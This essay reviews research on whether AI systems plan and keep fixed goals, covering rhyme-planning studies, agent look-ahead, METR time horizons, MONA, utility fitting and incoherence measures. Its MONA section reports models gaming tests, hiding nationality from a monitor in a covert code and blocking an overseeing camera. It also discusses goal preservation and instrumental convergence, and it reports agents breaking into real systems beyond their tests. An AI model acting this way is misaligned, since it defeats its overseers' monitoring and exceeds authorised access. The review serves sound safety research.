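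Other researchers found networks that had learned collections of narrow rules. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, language models add and multiply with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to patterns such as a number falling within a certain range, and many of these responses combine to select the answer. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reached a similar conclusion for a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier studies had shown that such networks represent the state of the board and use it to choose moves. The later analysis suggests that the network works out that state with many local rules, so a network can have a model of the board and still rely on heuristics.

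Models built in this way can be inaccurate. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced detours, performance fell sharply. A planner with this map would also have failed, much as a reactive policy does when builders block the corridor, so the result is evidence against an accurate model but not against planning.

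### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one word fragment at a time, so a rhyming couplet is a small test of whether they prepare for a later word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In Anthropic's example of the finding, the model follows "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line that ends in "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model more often ended on another rhyme, such as "habit", and changed the words leading up to it. When they inserted "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model would write that word.

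Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, note that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they calculated the average difference in a model's activity at the end of the first line. Adding that difference at a single position usually switched the second line to the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without the addition. Words earlier in the second line changed too. Gemma 2 9B, for example, originally wrote a line in which "true joy will sing", but with the addition it wrote about soaring "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even at a billion parameters.

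That conclusion may be too strong, because it depends on where the change was made. Suppose the first line ends in "fright". A model can choose "night" at the line break and write towards it, or it can start the second line without having chosen a rhyme and look back at "fright" when it needs one. Changing the model's representation of "fright" would alter the rhyme in both cases.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the effects of the last word and the line break by intervening on each in turn. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the biggest model of each family, probes at the line break could partly predict the coming rhyme. But replacing the activity there substantially changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, which produced the substituted rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. In the other models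 the effect was close to zero, while changing the last word usually worked well, except in the smallest models. Most of these models apparently had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it.

In Gemma-3-27B, five components that copy information between positions accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect. The study used only five pairs of prompts, so its percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large. Ma and Rui don't know what causes the difference. Size alone can't explain it, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large.

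### Preparing for a word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it chooses a word in advance and makes the words before it lead there. In their simplest test, a model has to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", the model must already have settled on "accountant".

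"Latent Planning Emerges with Scale" tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose "a" or "an" to suit the word that should come next, such as "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest was right in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed "an". Activity representing "accountant" strengthened activity for "an". Removing the "accountant" activity made "an" less likely, and amplifying it fivefold helped models that had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these had the beginnings of the same mechanism. But the plan reaches only one word past the article, and the result is not evidence that the models compared several possible sentences.

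Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in couplets. They could often make the larger models switch rhymes by changing the models' activity at the end of the first line, and this also altered the middle of the second line. To test whether the new middle prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the original and altered second lines and had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from either beginning, so the altered wording had not made the rhyme easier to reach.

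The language models' plans are therefore much shorter than the fifty steps in Sokoban. The rhyming word in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight word fragments after the line break, and most of their models showed no sign of using a plan even over that distance. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the fragment eight places ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies.

Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for separate problems, even though text is an extremely varied training task. They think a model learns to plan in one situation at a time, depending on how common the situation is and how much it matters for the training score. This is some evidence against the claim that varied tasks produce a general planner. The findings are more consistent with a model that adds planning where its heuristics fall short than with one that replaces them with a single search procedure.

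They also suggest that this is because next-word training always gives the model the correct preceding words, so choosing "a" instead of "an" doesn't make the following word any harder to predict. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so its training should favour preparing for later words more strongly. The open models in these studies are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the results don't rule out more general planning in those systems.

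### Agents that choose one step at a time

Language-model agents do much of their work in writing, where they can work out a plan before acting. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning often isn't planning, because the agent picks whatever looks best at the moment. They tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. Every question had a valid path to the answer, so failures came from the agent's choices, not missing information.

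The experiment compared agents that used the same underlying model but selected each step differently. Some steps scored well at first but led somewhere worse. The single-step agent took the option with the highest immediate score. Beam search kept several partial paths but ranked them by the same kind of score. The look-ahead agent simulated a short way ahead before choosing. FLARE, the researchers' method, simulated three steps ahead by default, used the results to revise its estimates of earlier choices, committed to one step, and then planned again.

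| Method | Average step at which the agent first went wrong | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1.6 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look-ahead | 2.8 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

On the harder of the two main sets of questions, average accuracy across models rose from 59.8 per cent with single steps to 71.8 per cent with FLARE. Looking further ahead helped more than keeping more paths open. If looking ahead helps this much on long tasks, training on them should favour planning, or local scores that already reflect future outcomes.

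Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by local scores can be arbitrarily bad. Whenever an agent prefers one action to another, there is an environment where the preferred action earns nothing and the other leads to a huge reward. If the coffee robot always turns left at the lifts, for example, the kitchen could be on the right and a dead end on the left.

But in this proof the scores are fixed before the environment is chosen, whereas training adjusts them to the environment. A reactive policy that has learned the long-term value of each turn can take the best route by choosing the highest-scoring turn at every junction. The result therefore limits only agents with short-sighted scores.

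One of the paper's comparisons supports this reading. In ALFWorld, a simulated environment where agents complete tasks through sequences of tool calls, an ordinary prompted agent succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, and 77.8 per cent with FLARE. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4 per cent without an added search procedure, though Wang and colleagues describe its look-ahead as only partial. Training had apparently put most of the benefit of planning into the model's parameters or its written reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show which.

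### Tasks of many hours

Current agents can complete much longer tasks than these. METR, which measures AI capabilities, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

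METR's time horizon describes the length of the whole task, not how far ahead the agent looks when choosing an action. An agent could finish a sixteen-hour task by repeatedly looking a few steps ahead, acting and checking the result.

An agent would still have to be very reliable to complete a long task. Suppose a task takes 500 actions and any mistake causes failure. To succeed half the time, the agent can make only about one mistake per 720 actions on average. It can make more if it can notice and repair them. The single-step agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment rarely recovered from mistakes, so an agent that handles long tasks must differ from them. It could plan, make better choices at each step or correct its own mistakes.

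Some of an agent's competence may also lie outside the network. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which may store notes, run tools and retry failed steps, and the same model can complete longer tasks with better software. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) give this as a reason for caution in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks. They treat METR's trend as a measured result but note that people dispute whether it extends to messier real work. They also report that agents still lose track of earlier decisions or declare unfinished work complete.

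METR's results weaken the expectation that AI systems will handle only short tasks well, at least in the kinds of work its tests cover. They provide little evidence about which cognition makes longer tasks possible. None of the interpretability studies above examined the internals of a leading agent while it worked for hours, so the best evidence about mechanisms comes from small networks. Little is known about the mechanisms of the systems that provide the best evidence about long tasks.

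### Rewarding one step at a time

Another way to learn what training produces is to change how far ahead it gives credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared two methods that used the same rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action aₜ in state sₜ counts for its own reward plus the expected later rewards:

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

E is the expected value, and γ is the discount factor introduced earlier. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) keeps only the first term. That term may include an overseer's judgement of how helpful the action will be later, so that the agent can still learn to do useful preparatory work. The overseer must base this judgement on whether the action seems sensible, not on what happens afterwards.

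In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which let poor code pass. It earned a high training reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, the model got no credit for writing easy tests when its code later passed them. It earned a lower training reward than under ordinary reinforcement learning but wrote better code. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

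In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned a hidden code, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality, and became much worse when the researchers switched the nationality labels. Switching the labels made no difference to a model trained with MONA.

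The code came back when the researchers changed the source of approval. They let a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the task and used the result as the score, instead of judging the rewritten text. This again gave the first step credit for its real consequences, and the model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of the text.

These experiments support the expectation that short training objectives discourage strategies spread over several steps. But the experiments are small. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had to instruct the programming model to start out as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve. MONA also can't prevent a model from exploiting a flaw within a single step. It doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent either, because a model may bring longer-term behaviour from earlier training, just as a model trained to predict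 the next word can write a coherent paragraph.

A third experiment used a longer task in a simple grid world. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every other step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could get both boxes into the hole by first using one to block the camera. If the intended route, with one box, takes 5 steps, it earns 1 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.96 points, while a 15-step route that blocks the camera earns 2 − 13 × 0.01 = 1.87. Blocking the camera has no immediate benefit, so an agent optimised one step at a time, with good approval scores, never learned to do it. As the optimisation horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera.

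In this experiment, the researchers computed the value of each action in advance and stored the results in a table, so the agent looked up its next move instead of planning while it acted. Ordinary long-horizon optimisation had produced a reactive policy that blocked a camera to collect a reward many steps later, although that behaviour looks like the work of a planner.

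## Whether a planner must have one fixed goal

Proponents of reactive policies treat planning, in the sense of reasoning about consequences, as the same property as having a fixed goal. If they are right, every sign of planning in a trained network is also a sign of a fixed goal; otherwise, the stability of an AI's goals would have to be shown separately.

### How many things an agent wants

The word "monomaniacal" has confused this dispute. Yudkowsky objects to it because he thinks a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

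The critic is right that an agent with fixed goals can have more than one. But the proponents reply that by "one fixed goal" they mean values that stay the same in every context, however many there are. They think a very capable agent could lack such values, wanting one thing today and something else tomorrow.

The proponents distinguish two kinds of incoherence. Someone who goes out for ice cream and no longer wants it by the time they get home has preferences that conflict over time. Someone who wants ice cream and can easily get it, but fails to do so, has chosen badly. Only the second person lacks competence. The proponents conclude that the constancy of an agent's preferences is independent of its intelligence and performance.

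This reply undermines their own use of Occam's razor. If constancy is independent of competence, an agent can plan well without a fixed goal, so whether planning is simple or complex gives no evidence about whether the agent's goals stay fixed.

### Goals that arrive with the task

A language-model assistant might plan a train journey for one user and a dinner menu for the next. It can use the same knowledge and planning method for both, because the goal comes from the user's request. In the earlier 400-square maze, a planner needed 9 bits to store its goal. A planner that reads its destination from a screen doesn't need those 9 bits, but it needs a short instruction to look at the screen, so either planner could have the slightly shorter description.

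People who expect fixed goals can point out that one stored goal is shorter than a table of goals. One destination takes 9 bits and fifty take 450, so a simplicity prior would favour the single goal by 2^441 to 1 if both planners performed equally well. But if training rewards a different destination in each of fifty contexts, a planner with one destination fails in most of them. The alternative to the table is then the rule "go where the screen says", which is much shorter. The same reply applies to Ngo's argument that compression simplifies goals.

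A robot can follow the screen in two ways, which can lead to different behaviour. If its goal is for coffee to reach whichever desk the screen shows, it could succeed by changing the screen to show the nearest desk. Another robot reads "Sam's desk" and then has the goal of getting coffee to Sam. Changing the screen wouldn't help this robot, but it might have a reason to stop anyone else from changing the screen during the delivery. A satellite navigation device doesn't have this problem because it only compares routes, while an agent that can cover the screen can consider that option too.

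Training may not distinguish between these two robots if neither can touch the screen. Both plan and take their destination from the context, but only the first has a goal that stays the same from one delivery to the next.

### When a planner would protect its goal

In the best-known argument for stable goals, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he judges the future by his present values, which oppose killing. A planner that foresees a change in its goal would have the same kind of reason to prevent it.

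Whether a planner must have one fixed goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose the coffee robot delivers coffee until six, when a timer switches its goal to collecting lost property. At five, it could disable the timer, which would take as long as two deliveries but let it deliver ten more cups to the night staff.

- If it judges everything until midnight by its present goal, disabling the timer gains ten cups and costs two, so it gains eight.
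- If it counts only what happens before six, it loses two cups and gains nothing.
- If it judges each hour by the goal that the timetable sets for that hour, it loses two cups and also leaves the lost property where it is.

Only the first robot has a reason to disable the timer. It adds up U(sₜ, c₀), where sₜ is the outcome at time t and c₀ is its present context. The third robot adds up U(sₜ, cₜ), where cₜ is the context the timetable sets for time t. It would have a reason to protect the timetable, so it has a fixed goal at a higher level. The second robot has no reason to do either, because its horizon ends before the change.

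The 2022 forum post *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* accepts that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but asks how the agent would acquire such a goal. It describes the usual picture as a "wrapper" around an AI's skills, in which an outer process with one permanent goal decides when to use routines for tasks such as winning at chess, proving theorems or predicting people. The post points out that people reason about consequences in many parts of life without such a wrapper, and that their goals change, which they often welcome.

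One answer in the discussion of that post is that unstable goals tend to become stable. The example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, and the werewolf has a reason to resist. If one keeps turning on a switch that the other keeps turning off, both waste effort. They disagree about which goal to pursue, but each prefers a stable goal to endless conflict, so they could do better by agreeing on a compromise and changing themselves to pursue it.

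Alice's two selves know about each other, care about what happens during the other's turn, and want incompatible things. An assistant that plans a trip in one conversation and a menu in another may meet none of these conditions. The argument applies more strongly to an agent that has a long memory and can modify itself, especially if it uses the same money or computers for conflicting projects.

Other participants thought that goals might keep changing even in capable systems. One suggested that a system would compromise between its existing values and new ones, much as a person who takes up utilitarianism to choose a charity might limit it where it conflicts with "don't steal". Another noted that reinforcement learning changes a system's values whether or not its old values favour the change. Designers could also build an agent that is uncertain about its goal and learns what people want.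 Such an agent would have a reason to listen to corrections, because they are evidence about its goal.

An agent can even have an incentive to change its goals deliberately. If others can inspect its goals, it may bargain better after adopting one that makes its promises or threats credible. Some agents therefore do have an incentive to keep their goals stable, but it depends on their horizon, their memory and how they can modify themselves.

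### Different goals, same intermediate steps

A system might be dangerous without keeping any goal for long. Money, computing power and continued operation help with many goals, so agents with different goals may take similar steps, a pattern called *instrumental convergence*. Some alignment researchers argue that an AI with a new goal in every session would pose roughly the same risk as one with a permanent goal, because it could work out each time that these steps are useful.

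This weakens the proponents' conclusion about catastrophe more than their claim about goals. They say that an agent whose goals shift might stop at an intermediate step or undo it later, and that a superintelligence with shifting goals might have almost no net effect on the universe. But some effects don't cancel out. If an agent demolishes a building for one goal and then loses interest in that goal, the building stays demolished, and any computers the agent took over may be useful for its next goal.

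The steps must still be worth taking within each session. A robot with three minutes to deliver one cup gains nothing from raising money for a second building. In a session that lasts for months, such steps are worth taking for many more goals.

A critic of the argument about sessions replied that developers who can set the goal each time can also set limits on how the AI pursues it. For example, they could tell it never to take any action its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood that action. This would make context-dependent goals considerably safer, provided the system treated the limit as part of its goal rather than as an obstacle.

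Another participant in the 2022 discussion argued that large effects require some consistency. For example, an agent can't build a bridge if its actions keep undoing one another. This is a good reason to expect an agent's goals to be stable during a project, but much less reason to expect it to have the same goal in the next one.

### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Some arguments for fixed goals are based on intelligence rather than planning. An agent with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off by its own standards. For example, it might pay to swap one item for another and then pay to swap back. A very capable agent should avoid such losses, so it should look like an expected utility maximiser.

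Rohin Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that this tells us almost nothing about the agent. For any policy, one can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Any policy maximises a utility function that gives the highest reward to whatever action the policy takes at each step. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Neither seems to have a goal, and nobody could exploit either one through its preferences. Shah adds that an agent could forecast the future very well without using those forecasts to choose its actions.

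The construction doesn't make the description any shorter. Anyone who has the policy can write down U, and anyone who has U can recover the policy by choosing the action worth 1. Their shortest descriptions therefore differ by at most a constant:

|K(U) − K(π)| ≤ c

Saying that an agent maximises a utility function is informative only if we limit the function's complexity. In the maze, listing the robot's arrows took 800 bits. If an observer already knows the map, specifying the goal square takes 9 bits, and a general route-finder can then work out the arrows.

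Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be relatively simple. But a simple function can depend on context. "Reach the square shown on the screen" is a short goal, yet the target changes whenever the screen shows a different square. Limiting complexity therefore makes it meaningful to say that an agent maximises utility, but does not show that the agent wants the same outcomes in every context.

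### Preferences that fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether the preferences of language models fit a fairly simple function. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the choices:

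P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between two utilities into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time. By default, the method compares roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers tested the fitted utilities on comparisons not used to fit them.

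The utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of these choices for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 per cent for simulated answers that picked "A" or "B" at random. The fit was generally better in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples were preference cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average.

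Mazeika and colleagues also found that probes could predict the fitted utilities from the internal activity of larger models. They conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. Their utility fit is better evidence than Shah's construction would provide, because it uses only two numbers per outcome to predict thousands of choices.

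But the comparisons all came from the same kind of short question, so they don't show whether a ranking that is coherent in one setting stays the same in others. The coffee robot could have one consistent ranking by day and the reverse by night, and each would pass this test if the researchers measured it separately. To test for fixed goals, they would have to compare rankings across different conversations, roles and tasks.

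The method presents each pair of outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome in half of the trials, and the method records it as indifferent. Reversing the order is a sensible way to remove this bias from the ranking, but it also means that the method records a strong dependence on context as a weak preference.

It's also unclear how much a model's answers reveal about what it will do. A model that predicts how a thoughtful person would answer might rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model so that its preferences moved towards those of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. So coherent preferences are not necessarily hard to change, at least in current models.

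### Are the failures of AI systems consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through mistakes. If a model pursues the wrong goal, one might expect it to fail in the same way each time. If it pursues no stable goal, its failures should vary. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and close to 1 if almost all of the error comes from inconsistency.

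One version of the measure uses squared differences between probabilities. The table shows this version applied to a coffee robot that should go to Sam's desk but could go to one of three wrong desks, including Kim's.

| Where the robot goes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always to Kim | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% to Sam, 20% to each wrong desk | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
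| 70% to Sam, 30% to Kim | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 99% to Sam, 1% to Kim | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually sampled at least thirty answers per question. The models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

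Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the answers with longer reasoning were considerably more incoherent. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all but Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that a model is uncertain, rather than the cause of its inconsistency.

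The results for model size were mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. So the experiments don't show that more capable models are less coherent in general.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. They apparently learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. This suggests that inconsistent behaviour can come from pursuing a fixed goal poorly, which the proponents distinguish from changing preferences.

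Averaging several answers removes much of the variance. For the robot with 60 per cent error-incoherence, averaging ten choices would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and the error-incoherence to 13 per cent. But an agent acting in the world often can't repeat an action ten times and take the average.

### What critics dispute about the measure

In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues describe failures as "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that this confuses a technical quantity with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so that nearly all its error is variance, and asked why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue a harmful goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an author of the study, replied that this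 would be a much better position to be in, and that he trusts measured trends in errors more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

His preference for measurement is reasonable, but the last two rows of the table show a problem with this quantity. The robot goes to Kim whenever it errs. In general, if a system pursues the same wrong outcome in a fraction p of its attempts and the right one otherwise, its error-incoherence on this version of the measure is 1 − p. A system that competently pursued one harmful goal in 1 per cent of its attempts would therefore be rated 99 per cent incoherent, even though its misbehaviour was purposeful.

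The score also misses goals that depend on context. Suppose the robot always goes to Kim when the corridor is dark and to Sam when it is light. Researchers who repeat the test will find no errors with the lights on and only bias with the lights off. Hägele and colleagues did vary the example questions that models saw before some tasks, but they mainly measured variation within a question. A high score is therefore weak evidence for the context-dependent goals that the proponents expect.

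*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the results on reasoning length could plausibly have a cause unrelated to the tested models. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but argues that the error total combines failures with different causes and remedies. Both criticisms make it harder to infer from that total what kind of system produced the errors.

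Another commenter made the weaker objection that the conclusion is implausible because AI companies are making agents that stay coherent over ever longer tasks. A model can become more consistent even as inconsistency accounts for a larger share of its remaining error. For example, if its total error falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the incoherent share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, its variance still falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

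The study's idea comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who asked people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence or coherence. Separate groups did the two rankings, and the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This result depends on what people mean by coherence. A commenter on the essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, noticed that it places a thermostat among the most coherent systems, although a thermostat only responds to a stimulus. A thermostat appears to pursue a goal only in a narrow range of circumstances. By the essay's standard, a reactive policy could be more coherent than a planner.

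Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They describe a language model as a system that moves through a vast space of possible states, and point out that only a vanishingly small share of such systems optimise a fixed objective. This argument resembles the proponents' picture of arrows that all point uphill, and Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments applies to it too.

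The researchers limit this conclusion further in their discussion. They believe the rewards in their tests had no meaningful flaws. But they worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models become more capable, because the other errors will shrink. A capable model would then fail consistently by doing what its training rewarded.

### Agents that pursued a test too far

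The proponents also argue from experience that language-model agents know enough to attempt something drastic, such as copying themselves to other computers as a first step towards removing people, but that nobody has seen a serious, spontaneous attempt in real conditions. They think it unlikely that alignment techniques already work well enough to explain the lack of attempts, or that the agents are hiding their plans, so they conclude that the agents don't have constant utility functions.

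That conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent can have a constant goal without having a reason to make an attempt. It might want something modest, or wait because it expects to fail. Its task might also end before a long plan could succeed. The absence of such attempts is some evidence against agents that pursue an ambitious goal at every opportunity, but it is little evidence about fixed goals in general.

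In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in cyber-security tests had broken into the systems of real organisations outside the tests. METR investigated OpenAI's case and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so its models may not have known where the boundary was.

These incidents are evidence that agents can pursue an objective through many steps and past the limits their developers intended. They don't show that the objective would outlast the task. The agents may have adopted the test's objective only for that session, as an instructed planner would. Or they may have had a lasting desire to score well, which would give them a different target in each test. Either would explain why they persisted within one test. Researchers could begin to distinguish the two by giving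 the same model an unrelated task with no score, leaving the old scorer within reach, and checking whether the model returns to it.
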